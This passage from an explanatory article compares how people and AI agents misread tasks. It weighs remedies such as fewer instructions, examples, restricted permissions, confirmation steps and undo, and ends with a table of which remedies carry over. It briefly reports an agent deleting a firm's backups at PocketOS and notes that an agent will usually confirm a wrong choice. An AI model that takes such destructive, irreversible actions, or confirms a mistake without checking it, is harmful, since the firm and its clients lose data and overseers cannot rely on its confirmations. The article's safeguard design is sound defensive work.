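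Giving fewer instructions at once may also help. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best models of the time included 68% of them. Yang and colleagues found that performance declined even with much shorter lists of more realistic requirements. People also lose track of long lists, but they can tick off the items one at a time. An agent can do something similar if the manager splits the job into steps and has it check each result.

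Examples are a remedy less specific to models, since people learn from them too. They closed the gap between models and people in Lampinen's test, but the examples in Li and colleagues' training did not teach their model to ask questions. Two or three client folders, each showing the right decision and the reason for it, would probably help either worker, as long as they included a doubtful case like Harlow.

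### Limiting the damage

The remedies so far try to prevent mistakes, while permissions, confirmation and undo limit the harm a mistake can do. These limits work even if no one knows why the worker made the mistake. Neither a human assistant nor an agent can delete Harlow's folder using an account that can't delete files. Khatri's study relied on such limits by running the agents on a machine without outside network access, removing passwords and blocking the commands for publishing code, so no agent could publish anything even if it misread its task.

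Being able to undo a worker's mistakes can help more than greatly improving the worker's understanding. Suppose, as before, that a worker is wrong about 20 of 400 folders, and that rebuilding a deleted folder takes ten hours while restoring an archived one takes ten minutes.

| What the manager does | Mistakes that get through | Time needed to repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 200 hours |
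| Writes a better brief, which halves the mistakes | 10 | 100 hours |
| Reads the list first and catches 38% of the mistakes | About 12 | About 124 hours |
| Has the worker archive the folders instead of deleting them | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The figures are invented, apart from the 38%, which comes from Zheng and colleagues' participants. Archiving does best by far because it makes each mistake easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices the mistake before the firm empties the archive. The archive also has to be somewhere the worker can't delete it, unlike the backups that the agent deleted at PocketOS.

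Nobody can undo an email to the wrong client, so permissions matter more there. The agent could write drafts that only a person can send. To avoid approval fatigue, the firm should require confirmation for only a few irreversible steps like this one. The confirmation should require a fact that exposes the mistake, such as the street address that a tool required in Zhao and colleagues' simulated shop. Asking "Are you sure?" would not have exposed it, because an agent that has picked the wrong customer will usually answer yes.

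### Which remedies carry over

The table covers the remedies in these studies, and "untested" means that none of them measured the effect.

| Remedy | People | AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Effect on results untested; newcomers often hold back | Recovered much of the success lost to vague requests, mostly with simulated users | Probably, but getting the worker to ask takes different steps |
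| Structured hand-off with read-back | Errors fell by 23% under I-PASS | Untested | Unknown |
| Approving a plan or draft first | Reviewers missed most errors | Reviewers missed most faults | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Stating the purpose | No controlled test | No direct test in requests; reasons in training helped | Unknown |
| Onboarding files | Untested | Changed working habits but not success on well-specified tasks | Unknown; most promising for facts the worker can't find |
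| Pay, tips and threats | Can address a worker's reason for hurrying; effect untested | No general effect on test scores | No |
| Rewarding useful questions in training | No direct equivalent | Made small models ask more selectively | No |
| Fewer instructions at once | Untested | Models followed a larger share of them | Unknown |
| Restarting with one complete instruction | Not possible in the same way | Better than adding corrections | No |
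| Permissions, confirmation and undo | Limit the damage whatever the cause | Limit the damage whatever the cause | Yes |
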